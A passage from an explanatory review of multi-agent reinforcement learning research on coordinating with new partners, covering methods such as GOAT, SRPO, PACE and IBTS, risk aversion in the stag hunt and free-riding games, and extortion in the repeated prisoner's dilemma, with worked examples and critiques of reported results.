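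The estimate of regret can be too low, though, when a partner plays badly with a copy of itself. For example, a partner that only fills pots scores nothing with its copy because neither delivers the soup. Its estimated regret is then zero or less, even if a good agent could score 200 with it by doing the deliveries. GOAT's adversary is therefore not rewarded for choosing such a partner, even though people often divide the work this way. Comparing the agent with an approximate best response, as ZSC-Eval does, would fix this but would require training a best response for every new partner.

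Measuring regret in points also favours skilled partners. If even the best possible teammate could earn only 40 points with a beginner, the regret can't exceed 40, while regret with an expert can reach 200. An agent could fail completely with beginners while training continues to concentrate on experts. GOAT showed a similar bias in a one-step matrix game with several solutions. It covered all the solutions but gave little weight to those with low payoffs. Chaudhary and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it may reduce robustness, since a partner may insist on one of the poorer solutions.

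### The trial with 40 people

Chaudhary and colleagues recruited 40 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each played six rounds, one with each of six agents, in random order. Five of the agents came from GOAT, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, and GAMMA trained on a MEP population. The sixth was trained with a behavioural clone. The kitchens were Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter.

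In Counter Circuit, GOAT scored significantly higher than FCP, CoMeDi and the clone-trained agent, but not significantly higher than MEP ($p=1.0$) or GAMMA ($p=0.35$). Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that GOAT, MEP and GAMMA were all close to the best possible score. That may be only partly right, because in Liang and colleagues' earlier trial, a version of GAMMA that also used human recordings scored 91 in Counter Circuit, against 81 for the version in this trial.

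In the Multi-strategy Counter layout, GOAT scored significantly higher than all five alternatives and 38% higher than the previous best method. A search for difficult partners should help most in this layout, because a partner's choice between onions and tomatoes changes what the agent should do.

The reported p-values are hard to believe, however. The one for the comparison with CoMeDi is $9.5\times10^{-181}$. With 40 people who each played one round with each agent, the two averages would have to be hundreds of standard deviations apart to produce it. The analysis probably treated many measurements from the same round as independent. GOAT may well be better in this kitchen, but the p-values don't show how certain that is.

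GOAT also learned faster than the population methods when Chaudhary and colleagues tested the agents with a human proxy during training. Its adversary needs an extra game to measure each partner's score when paired with a copy of itself, so a fair comparison of how much training each method needs has to count those games. Like GAMMA, GOAT depends on enough varied games to train the generative model.

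### Free-riding

A partner can also be difficult because it leaves the work to others. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study games in which the players share a reward $R$ but each pays a private cost $c_i$ for its own effort:

$$u_i=R(a)-c_i(a_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $a$ is the list of all players' actions and $a_i$ is player $i$'s action. In their simplest example, two players each decide whether to do a job. If at least one does it, both receive 1, and anyone who works loses 0.4. In one stable outcome, the first player always works and earns 0.6, while the second never works and earns 1. Neither gains by changing alone, because the first would earn 0 by stopping and the second would earn only 0.6 by starting.

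Training can settle on an arrangement where one agent does the job and the other free-rides, and the pair's scores look fine. This fails in cross-play when two free-riders from different runs are paired, because neither does the job.

Qu and colleagues propose making each agent averse to the risk that its partner will behave differently. They call this strategic risk aversion. Let $x_i$ be player $i$'s strategy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions, $x_{-i}$ the strategies of the others, and $U_i$ player $i$'s expected payoff. The risk-averse player maximises

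$$U_i^{\tau}(x_i,x_{-i})=\min_{p}\left[U_i(x_i,p)+\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,x_{-i})\right]$$

An imaginary adversary replaces the other players' strategy with a worse one, $p$, and incurs a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. The parameter $\tau$ sets how risk-averse the player is. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the penalty becomes too large for the adversary to deviate, so the player considers only the average payoff. When $\tau$ is very high, the player prepares for the worst case.

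For a player with a fixed action, the minimum is $-\frac1\tau\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{-\tau u_i}]$. Suppose the partner does the job 95% of the time. Working yields 0.6 for certain, and free-riding yields 0.95 on average. With $\tau=1$, the risk-averse value of free-riding is 0.92. With $\tau=5$, it falls to 0.58, which is less than working yields, because the small chance that the partner won't do the job now outweighs the effort saved by free-riding.

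### The equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its own average payoff by changing only its own strategy. Qu and colleagues use a variant, the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, in which no player can raise the sum of its risk-averse payoff and a bonus for randomness. The bonus, $\epsilon$ times the entropy of the player's strategy, reflects that people don't always choose the best action, and it keeps every action at least slightly likely.

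The partner's randomness is necessary because the KL penalty is infinite for any action that the partner never takes. If the partner is deterministic, the adversary cannot deviate from its policy, however risk-averse the player is. The KL penalty also limits what the method can prepare an agent for, because the adversary is penalized heavily for following a routine throughout a game if the training partner rarely follows it.

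For symmetric two-player games with a finite number of actions, Qu and colleagues prove that free-riding fades as risk aversion grows. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two players' expected costs. There is a constant $C$, which depends on the game and on $\epsilon$, such that if

$$\tau>\frac{C}{\delta^2}$$

no equilibrium has a difference greater than $\delta$. To guarantee half the difference, $\tau$ may have to be four times as high. In the example with the job, the two free-riding equilibria disappear altogether once $\tau$ passes a threshold.

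Risk aversion can even raise the players' payoffs. In another example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance $\bar a$, and each pays for its own effort. At equilibrium, each pushes with an average force of

$$\frac{\bar a}{3-\tau\epsilon}$$

Without risk aversion, each robot supplies a third of the required force, so the object tends to stop short of the target. A risk-averse robot pushes more, to guard against the other robot pushing less. Each robot's payoff, which includes a penalty for effort, is highest at $\tau\epsilon=0.5$, where it supplies 40% of the required force. Above that value, the penalty for the extra effort outweighs the benefit to each robot.

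### From the equilibrium to an algorithm

Calculating the worst deviation exactly is impractical for neural networks. The training method, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), therefore gives each agent an adversary that plays in the partner's place. The agent, with policy $\pi_i$, trains with PPO to score well with the adversary. The adversary, with policy $\hat\pi_i$, trains on

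$$\max_{\hat\pi_i}\;-J_i(\pi_i,\hat\pi_i)-\frac1\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_{-i})$$

where $J_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ is the partner's current policy. An adversary that blocked the counter for a whole game would depart from the partner's policy at almost every timestep and pay for it each time. The partner is learning too, so what counts as a plausible deviation changes during training.

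Qu and colleagues compared SRPO with independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent trains with ordinary PPO alongside its partner. They gave both methods the same number of interactions with the environment. The first test was a modified version of Overcooked. The team earns 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, but each agent loses 0.2 points when it moves and 2 when it collides.

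IPPO always ended with one agent avoiding movement while the other did the work. Qu and colleagues tested IPPO and SRPO agents together in one cross-play matrix, with ten games of 128 timesteps per pair. The IPPO section looks like a checkerboard because scores are low wherever two free-riders are paired. SRPO's agents shared the work and scored higher, and their scores hardly changed with new partners. Free-riding remained at low $\tau$ and disappeared as $\tau$ increased, much as the theory predicts.

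The result is clear, but the game used here rewards free-riding. Ordinary Overcooked doesn't penalize movement, so an agent gains nothing by leaving a useful job undone. The experiment doesn't show how much of the cross-play gap in the usual kitchens comes from free-riding. Qu and colleagues also didn't compare SRPO with population methods or test it with people.

They ran three other tests:

- In Tag, two chasers try to catch a runner. SRPO scored slightly lower than IPPO in training, but its scores barely fell with new partners, while IPPO's fell sharply. SRPO also did better against a runner that neither method had trained with.
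- In a four-player version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks, SRPO's scores were more stable with unfamiliar partners. All the agents shared one policy, and a single adversary took the place of a randomly chosen player.
- In a debate, two small language models solved school maths problems over three rounds, and each saw the other's previous answer. With partners of different sizes, SRPO raised the share of problems that both models got right in all six pairings, by between 2 and 14 percentage points.

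The debate scores may partly reflect weaker models copying stronger partners, which raises the joint score even though it resembles free-riding. A 0.5-billion-parameter model and its 4-billion-parameter partner both gave the right answer to 87% of the problems, but the small model got only 41% right with a weak, untrained partner. However, SRPO also raised the trained models' own accuracy with the weak partner by 2 to 8 points.

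Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give another reason why the risk-averse equilibrium might help with new partners. A tiny change in the estimated payoffs can make a Nash equilibrium jump to a completely different strategy, while the risk-averse equilibrium changes smoothly. Separate training runs produce different estimates, so this smoothness should keep the resulting agents more alike. Using linear models instead of deep networks, they report competitive self-play scores and substantially more robust cross-play than with Nash-based methods.

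Their version of the equilibrium is also unique, which is a drawback when conventions are interchangeable. If passing on the left is as good as passing on the right, a unique equilibrium must give both the same probability. Each player would then choose a side at random, so two players who meet once would have a 50% chance of failing to coordinate.

### When risk aversion ends cooperation

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about risk aversion. It studies the stag hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, each earns 5. A player who hunts the stag alone loses 5, and hunting a hare earns 2 whatever the other player does. Hunting the stag therefore earns more on average only if the partner hunts it more than 70% of the time.

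Suppose the partner hunts the stag 80% of the time. Hunting the stag then yields an average reward of 3, with a standard deviation of 4. If a risk-averse player subtracts half the standard deviation from the average, the stag is worth only 1 and the hare is still worth 2, so the player stops cooperating. Protection against an unreliable partner therefore makes cooperation harder to maintain, which Ganguly and colleagues call the EVaR paradox, after the risk measure they use, entropic value-at-risk.

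This is consistent with Qu and colleagues, whose formula gives the same answer in the stag hunt, as the following table shows. I use $\tau=5$ for the shared job and $\tau=0.2$ for the stag hunt because the payoffs differ in size.

| | Shared job | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the partner cooperates | 95% | 80% |
| Cooperating: average payoff | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Cooperating: risk-averse value | 0.60 | 0.88 |
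| Not cooperating: average payoff | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Not cooperating: risk-averse value | 0.58 | 2.00 |

Risk aversion reverses the choice in both games, but in opposite directions, because it favours the action whose payoff depends least on the partner. That action is doing the work in the shared job and hunting a hare in the stag hunt.

Ganguly and colleagues propose applying risk aversion to the learning updates instead of the payoffs. When two agents learn together, each sees the other's experiments as unreliable behaviour. A few failed stag hunts can push an agent below the 70% threshold, after which it learns to hunt hares. Their algorithm, RATTL, therefore multiplies every update from a stag hunt by a trust factor:

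$$\frac{1}{1+\beta\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the estimated probability that the partner hunts the stag. With $\beta=1$, updates shrink by 20% at $\hat p=0.5$, where the partner is least predictable. "Risk" here means the danger of learning too much from a noisy partner, whereas Qu and colleagues use it to mean the danger that a partner will deviate from its usual strategy.

The paper claims that the trust factor lets agents cooperate with less reliable partners. This isn't obvious, because the factor shrinks the updates from successful hunts as well as failed ones. RATTL compares each result with the average of past rewards. If that average matched the agent's current expected reward, the factor would slow learning without changing which action the agent favours. The factor can protect cooperation when the average is still above the current expected reward because earlier rewards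 were higher.

The experiments are also hard to interpret, because the paper reverses the meaning of $\beta$'s sign between two of them. In one, with a very noisy partner, it calls agents with $\beta=1$ risk-seeking and those with $\beta=-1$ risk-averse. The $\beta=1$ agents hunted the stag more than 92% of the time, the $\beta=-1$ agents only about 10%, and ordinary PPO agents about 75%. In the other, where 40% of the partner's behaviour was noise, the labels are reversed. The $\beta=1$ agents cooperated only about half the time, and the $\beta=-1$ agents more than 90%.

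The risk-seeking agents keep cooperating in both experiments, but only because the label "risk-seeking" refers to opposite groups in the two. The results would be consistent if the second experiment applied $\beta$ to the payoffs. Ganguly and colleagues present it as evidence for the EVaR paradox, but they don't explicitly say that the method was different.

It is also unclear whether hunting the stag was a good choice in the first experiment. The partner's strategy came from random numbers, so it would hunt the stag about half the time on average, whatever the agent did. With the payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, an agent would average 0 from hunting stags and 2 from hunting hares. An agent that keeps hunting the stag with such a partner has stayed cooperative, but it isn't responding well to that partner.

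The effect of risk aversion should likewise depend on the kitchen's layout. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter works only if the other chef picks them up. A risk-averse agent might therefore carry the onions itself, which would make it more reliable with strangers but slower with a good partner. Testing SRPO in the original kitchens, without private costs, would measure this trade-off.

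## Adapting to a partner during play

Suppose a human partner's chef is standing next to a pot, holding an onion. The partner may be about to put the onion in, or may have left the keyboard. If the agent fetches another onion, it wastes a trip in the first case, but if it leaves the job to its partner, the pot stays empty in the second. The kitchen looks the same in both cases, so the agent needs the history of play to tell them apart.

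A partner's skill and style also become apparent only over a stretch of play, even if the agent can see the whole kitchen, as *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) points out. Knott and colleagues put their tests with a motionless partner in a separate memory category for this reason.

### What three still timesteps reveal

A small calculation shows how an agent could use the history. Assume that the partner has left in 10% of such situations and is playing normally in the rest. A partner who has left never moves. One who is playing stands still in 60% of timesteps, as Knott and colleagues' planner did when they fitted it to human games. If $p$ is the probability that the partner has left, Bayes' rule changes it after each still timestep to

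$$p'=\frac{p}{p+0.6\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose also that the team loses 10 points if the agent leaves the job to an absent partner, and 4 points if it takes the job over from an active one.

| Still timesteps seen | Probability that the partner has left | Expected cost of leaving the job | Expected cost of taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.4 | 3.1 |
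| 3 | 34% | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Taking over becomes the better choice once the probability passes 29%, which happens after the third still timestep. Three timesteps last less than half a second at the speed of Wang and colleagues' trials with people. Real pauses usually last several timesteps, so each additional still timestep is weaker evidence than the formula assumes, and a real agent should wait longer.

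If the partner moves on the third timestep instead, the probability that they are absent falls to zero, because an absent person can't press a key. The formula then keeps it at zero however long the partner later stands still. To detect people who leave mid-game, the agent must allow for a small chance of a change at every timestep.

The right moment to take over also depends on how often active partners normally pause. If they paused in only 10% of timesteps, a single still timestep would raise the probability that the partner is inactive to 53%, and the agent should take over at once. An agent that learned this from fast partners would keep taking tasks away from people.

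### Memory trained on reward alone

A recurrent network, which updates a memory $h_t$ at every timestep, can learn something similar without a predefined list of partner types. Training favours this only if knowing the partner increases the agent's reward.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used Overcooked to test when recurrent agents learn to model their partners. The agent's partners differed in how fast they could fill pots and how fast they could serve soup. The agent could tell its partner which of these jobs to do, so it benefited from finding out what the partner was good at. Across five kitchens, a recurrent agent trained with varied partners scored higher than both an agent without memory and a recurrent agent trained with one partner.

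To see what the memory held, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read the partner's speeds from $h_t$. At the start of a game, the probe did no better than one trained on random numbers, but its accuracy rose during play. Accuracy was highest for the agent trained with varied partners and lowest for a version trained with the same partners but unable to assign their jobs.

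The probe could also partly read the speeds from the agent that had trained with one partner, although that agent had no reason to learn them. A fast partner fills a pot sooner, so any memory of the kitchen probably contains traces of the partner's speed. Changes in what the agent does are therefore better evidence that it uses the information. Halfway through some games, the researchers replaced the partner with one that had the opposite strengths. The agent changed the partner's job, and soup production recovered in all three kitchens tested. The agent had practised this, since half of its training games could include such a switch. People also don't take orders the way these partners did, and the result suggests that an agent with less influence over its partner will learn less about it.

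An agent can behave differently with different partners without using memory. Teiletche and colleagues' PopGen agent filled the pots mainly when its partner didn't, which an agent could mostly do by checking whether the pots were empty. Zhang and colleagues test more directly whether their agent models its partner, by comparing the partner's predicted and actual moves. However, they infer the predicted move from the partner's change of position, so they can't distinguish standing still from using a pot.

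An agent with a memory may also fail to use it. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) show this in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a 16-round guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, using a code that differs from one Alice to another. Bob can guess the number, gaining 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or pass for 0 points. He then learns the true number.

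A Bob who passes whenever he sees an unfamiliar signal would need to pass only three times to learn a one-to-one code, because he can work out the last signal by elimination. He would earn about 13 points. But a Bob who hasn't yet learned to use his memory loses half a point per guess on average, so he can easily learn during training to pass every time. When Ni and colleagues trained one Bob with a growing pool of Alices, he adapted less well to new Alices as the pool grew.

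### Choosing among specialists

Ni and colleagues' remedy is to train several specialists and choose between them during play. Their method, TBS (Theory of Mind-based Best Response Selection), has four steps:

1. Build a varied population of partners.
2. Measure how similar two partners are by dividing their cross-play scores by their self-play scores. Two partners that each score 200 with themselves and 150 with each other have a similarity of 0.75.
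3. Group similar partners and train a best response to each group, along with networks that predict intentions such as picking up an onion.
4. During play, work out which group the new partner resembles and use the specialist for that group.

TBS outscored a single best response in Overcooked, and its lead grew with the number of training partners. The method makes learning easier because no single network has to handle every way of playing. But a partner who falls between two groups may get a specialist that suits neither.

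Ahmad and colleagues let the agent learn its own specialities, which they call skills. In their method, IAD (Intrinsic Action Disentanglement), a recurrent manager watches the game and picks one of five or six skills. A second policy carries out the chosen skill until a learned stopping rule returns control to the manager. Without further encouragement, all the skills tend to become the same, so the second policy gets an extra reward for making them different:

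$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{lo}}(\cdot\mid s,z)\,\|\,\bar\pi_{\text{lo}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{lo}}(\cdot\mid s,z)$ gives the action probabilities under skill $z$, and $\bar\pi_{\text{lo}}$ is the average of these probabilities over skills, weighted by how likely the manager is to choose each skill. Averaging this quantity over skills gives the same diversity measure as for CECP's training partners, with skills in place of partners.

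The formula for this reward has no term for the partner, although Ahmad and colleagues describe the reward as sensitive to the partner. Two skills that take different routes to the same pot would also earn it. Any sensitivity to the partner has to come from the manager, which uses the team's score to learn when each skill is useful.

IAD scored higher than three other methods with unseen self-play partners in all five original kitchens. In Counter Circuit, for instance, IAD averaged 60 points and FCP averaged 51. With a human proxy in that kitchen, the difference was smaller, with IAD at 44 and FCP at 38. All methods trained for only ten million timesteps, a hundredth of what FCP's developers used, so FCP was probably far from its best.

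Twenty-four people completed sessions with both IAD and HiPT, an earlier hierarchical method, and IAD's average score was higher in every kitchen. The paper reports improvements of 22% to 47%, but its listed averages give 30% (from 46 points to 60, in Coordination Ring) to 75% (from 20 to 35, in Forced Coordination). It gives no measure of spread for these averages. FCP would have been a harder comparison than HiPT, because it had outscored HiPT with the human proxy in all five kitchens.

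### When the partner is out of sight

An agent with a limited view has to remember where its partner went as well as how that partner behaves. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (October 2026) introduces PIP, which uses a separate recurrent network for this. The network learns to predict where the partner is and will be, what it will do in the next few timesteps, and what it tends to do over the rest of the game.

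During training, the network learns from records of what the partner really did. During play, it has only the agent's own observations. It also has to learn how uncertain to be. For the partner's location, the training target is a mixture

$$\alpha\,g_{\text{true}}+(1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{reach}}$$

where $g_{\text{true}}$ is concentrated around the partner's real position and $g_{\text{reach}}$ covers every area that the partner could have reached since the agent last saw it. A partner who left the view three timesteps ago can be at most three steps away, so the prediction starts narrow and widens. The policy receives the network's memory and a measure of its uncertainty about the partner's present location.

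PIP also changes the model that generates training partners. Its model is similar to GAMMA's but learns partly from the combined views of both agents, so partners that look alike from one agent's view remain distinct.

In a burrito-making game where each agent sees a seven-by-seven window, PIP played with 12 unseen partners. It scored 249 in an open kitchen, against 166 for GOAT, the best of six other methods. It also led clearly in a ring-shaped kitchen, 126 to 77, but its lead of 25 to 24 in a kitchen modelled on Forced Coordination was well within the margin of error. PIP also beat GAMMA and GOAT in Counter Circuit with a restricted view and in a mining game.

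The scores in the open kitchen with and without each part are more informative:

| | Ordinary partner generator | Generator trained with both views |
|---|---|---|
| Without the prediction network | 163 | 182 |
| With the prediction network | 183 | 249 |

The prediction network added 20 points with the ordinary generator and 67 with the better one. The 20-point gain could be chance, given standard errors of 11 and 12. Learning to identify partners seems to help much more when the training partners are more distinct from one another.

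In another test, the researchers cut off the network's message to the trained policy. The score fell most with partners who were often out of sight. This supports the explanation, but the test may overstate the message's benefit because the policy had always trained with it. In a separate study, 66 people played the burrito game with PIP, GAMMA and GOAT in random order. They scored highest with PIP and most often ranked it first.

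### Acting in order to find out

Sometimes an agent has to go out of its way to observe its partner, whereas the agents described so far learned from whatever they happened to see. In *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an Overcooked kitchen with nine recipes, where the agent cooks in one room and its partner serves from another. Each partner touches only the ingredients and dishes it likes. A wall hides the lower half of the kitchen, so the agent has to walk around it to see what the partner does there, and it earns no reward for the walk itself.

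Their method, PACE, pays the agent for finding out:

1. One network summarises all the agent's observations and actions with the present partner, including those from earlier games.
2. A second network reads this summary and gives a probability for each training partner.
3. The agent receives an extra reward equal to the probability given to the partner it is really playing with.
4. The extra reward shrinks to zero during training, so in the end only the task counts.

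With the 18 training partners in this kitchen, a blind guess earns an extra reward of about 0.06, and certain identification earns 1.

Over five games with each of nine unseen partners, PACE had a success rate of 55%. Five other methods, including an ordinary recurrent agent, succeeded about 10% of the time. Without the extra reward, PACE's success rate fell to 17% because the agent stopped visiting the lower half of the kitchen. Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents did well without such a reward, but they could learn about their partner just by doing the task.

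When Ma and colleagues replaced PACE's partner after five of ten games, the success rate was 44%. This result relied on a hand-written rule that erased the agent's memory when the reward changed. PACE averages over past games to form its summary, so without the rule, the first game with the new partner would make up only a sixth of that average.

An agent gives up some reward when it looks for information about other players. In a simple poker game, PACE played more aggressively in the first ten of 100 games, which forced opponents to show their cards more often. It lost some reward early on but finished with a higher average than the best alternative, 0.047 against 0.027 per game. Ma and colleagues note that with fewer games ahead, it may be better to settle for an imperfect strategy than to investigate. Someone who plays with an agent only once gets the lower reward while it investigates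 and little of the later benefit. PACE's developers didn't test it with people.

### Leading the partner

An agent can also try to change how the team plays. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, train a network to recognise which of several known teams the current game most resembles. Each known team $m$ has a quality score $S(m)$ between 0 and 1. If $p_t(m)$ is the probability that the network gives to team $m$, the current quality is

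$$Q_t=\sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m)$$

During training, the agent earns a bonus when this value rises over the next few timesteps. For example, if two known teams have scores of 0.4 and 0.9, and their probabilities change from 80% and 20% to 40% and 60%, the value rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the bonus is 0.2. The agent receives no penalty when the value falls. This keeps training stable, but an agent could in principle earn the bonus repeatedly by letting play get worse and then better.

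The method, Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), also changes how the known teams are trained, rewarding their members for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up with a useful action, such as passing on an onion. This helps most when many steps have to succeed before the team gets any reward. In a kitchen where onions must pass through a chain of chefs, IBTS scored 232 with two agents, against 199 for MEP. In Asymmetric Advantages, where rewards are easy to get, plain self-play scored slightly higher than IBTS (801 to 776).

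Sheng and Paleja compared IBTS with MEP and GAMMA in a trial with 30 people, using three kitchens for each team size. Ten people played alone with an agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with an agent. IBTS was significantly better in four of the 12 comparisons, beating both alternatives in the chain kitchen with one person and in Forced Coordination with two. The trial tested only the complete method, so the gains may come as much from better training teams as from recognising the team during play.

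The game also waited until everyone had chosen an action, so an agent never had to decide whether a motionless person was thinking or had left. Making that decision is a large part of the difficulty of real-time play.

### Partners outside the agent's experience

Like EIR-MAPPO with its loyal and hostile types, PACE and IBTS can identify an unfamiliar partner only by its similarity to partners they already know. More observations may then make the agent more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose a person is standing with a dish beside a pot that is still cooking. After ten timesteps without movement, the two-type calculation gives a 95% probability that this person has left, although waiting is sensible.

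An agent can also observe its partner's behavior correctly but explain it wrongly. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) gives the example of a person who always leaves bulky objects to a robot. The person may prefer other jobs or may be unable to lift the objects. If the robot is busy, it can leave a bulky object to the person only if the person is able to lift it.

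Their method uses planning instead of deep reinforcement learning. After each task, it plans how partners with different abilities would have done the task, and gives more weight to the abilities whose plans best match what the partner did. It carries this estimate of the partner's abilities over to their next task together. This worked well with simulated partners, but people often don't follow the best plan, and the method can wrongly infer from a detour that a person lacks an ability. Tisnikar and colleagues therefore compared behaviour with several varied plans for each set of abilities. On 225 recorded Overcooked games from 15 people, this gave much better estimates. The recordings can't show whether the better estimates would have improved teamwork.

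### Sequence models and extortion

An agent that adapts to its partner gives the partner a way to control it. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

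Their agents are sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything that has happened in the game so far. One version works like this:

1. The model learns to predict actions and rewards from games between players with random fixed strategies.
2. Before each move, it simulates how the game might continue after either choice and estimates the reward.
3. It makes the choice with the higher estimate more likely.
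4. It trains again on the games it has played and repeats the process.

After training with many fixed strategies, the model found a good response to each of them within a game of 100 rounds. Its weights stayed the same during the game, so all the adaptation came from reading the history.

Weis and colleagues then froze this model and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the other player while keeping most of the gains. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The extorter always defects after the other player defects, and cooperates only 60% of the time after the other player cooperates. The adaptive player does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.8 points per round, while the extorter earns 3.8. Nobody could extort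 a player that always defected, but that player would earn only 1 point per round against this extorter.

When two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. Agents trained from the start with a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners also came to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues told the agents who they were playing or left out the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting.

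In the usual kitchen both players receive the same points, so neither can take a larger share. But a person also cares about effort, as in Qu and colleagues' games with private costs, and an agent that does whatever its partner leaves undone makes it easy to do less. The agent in the numerical example takes over after three still timesteps, so a person who dislikes fetching onions could just stop moving and let the agent do it. Weis and colleagues didn't test games with a shared score, so it isn't known how far their result applies to such games.
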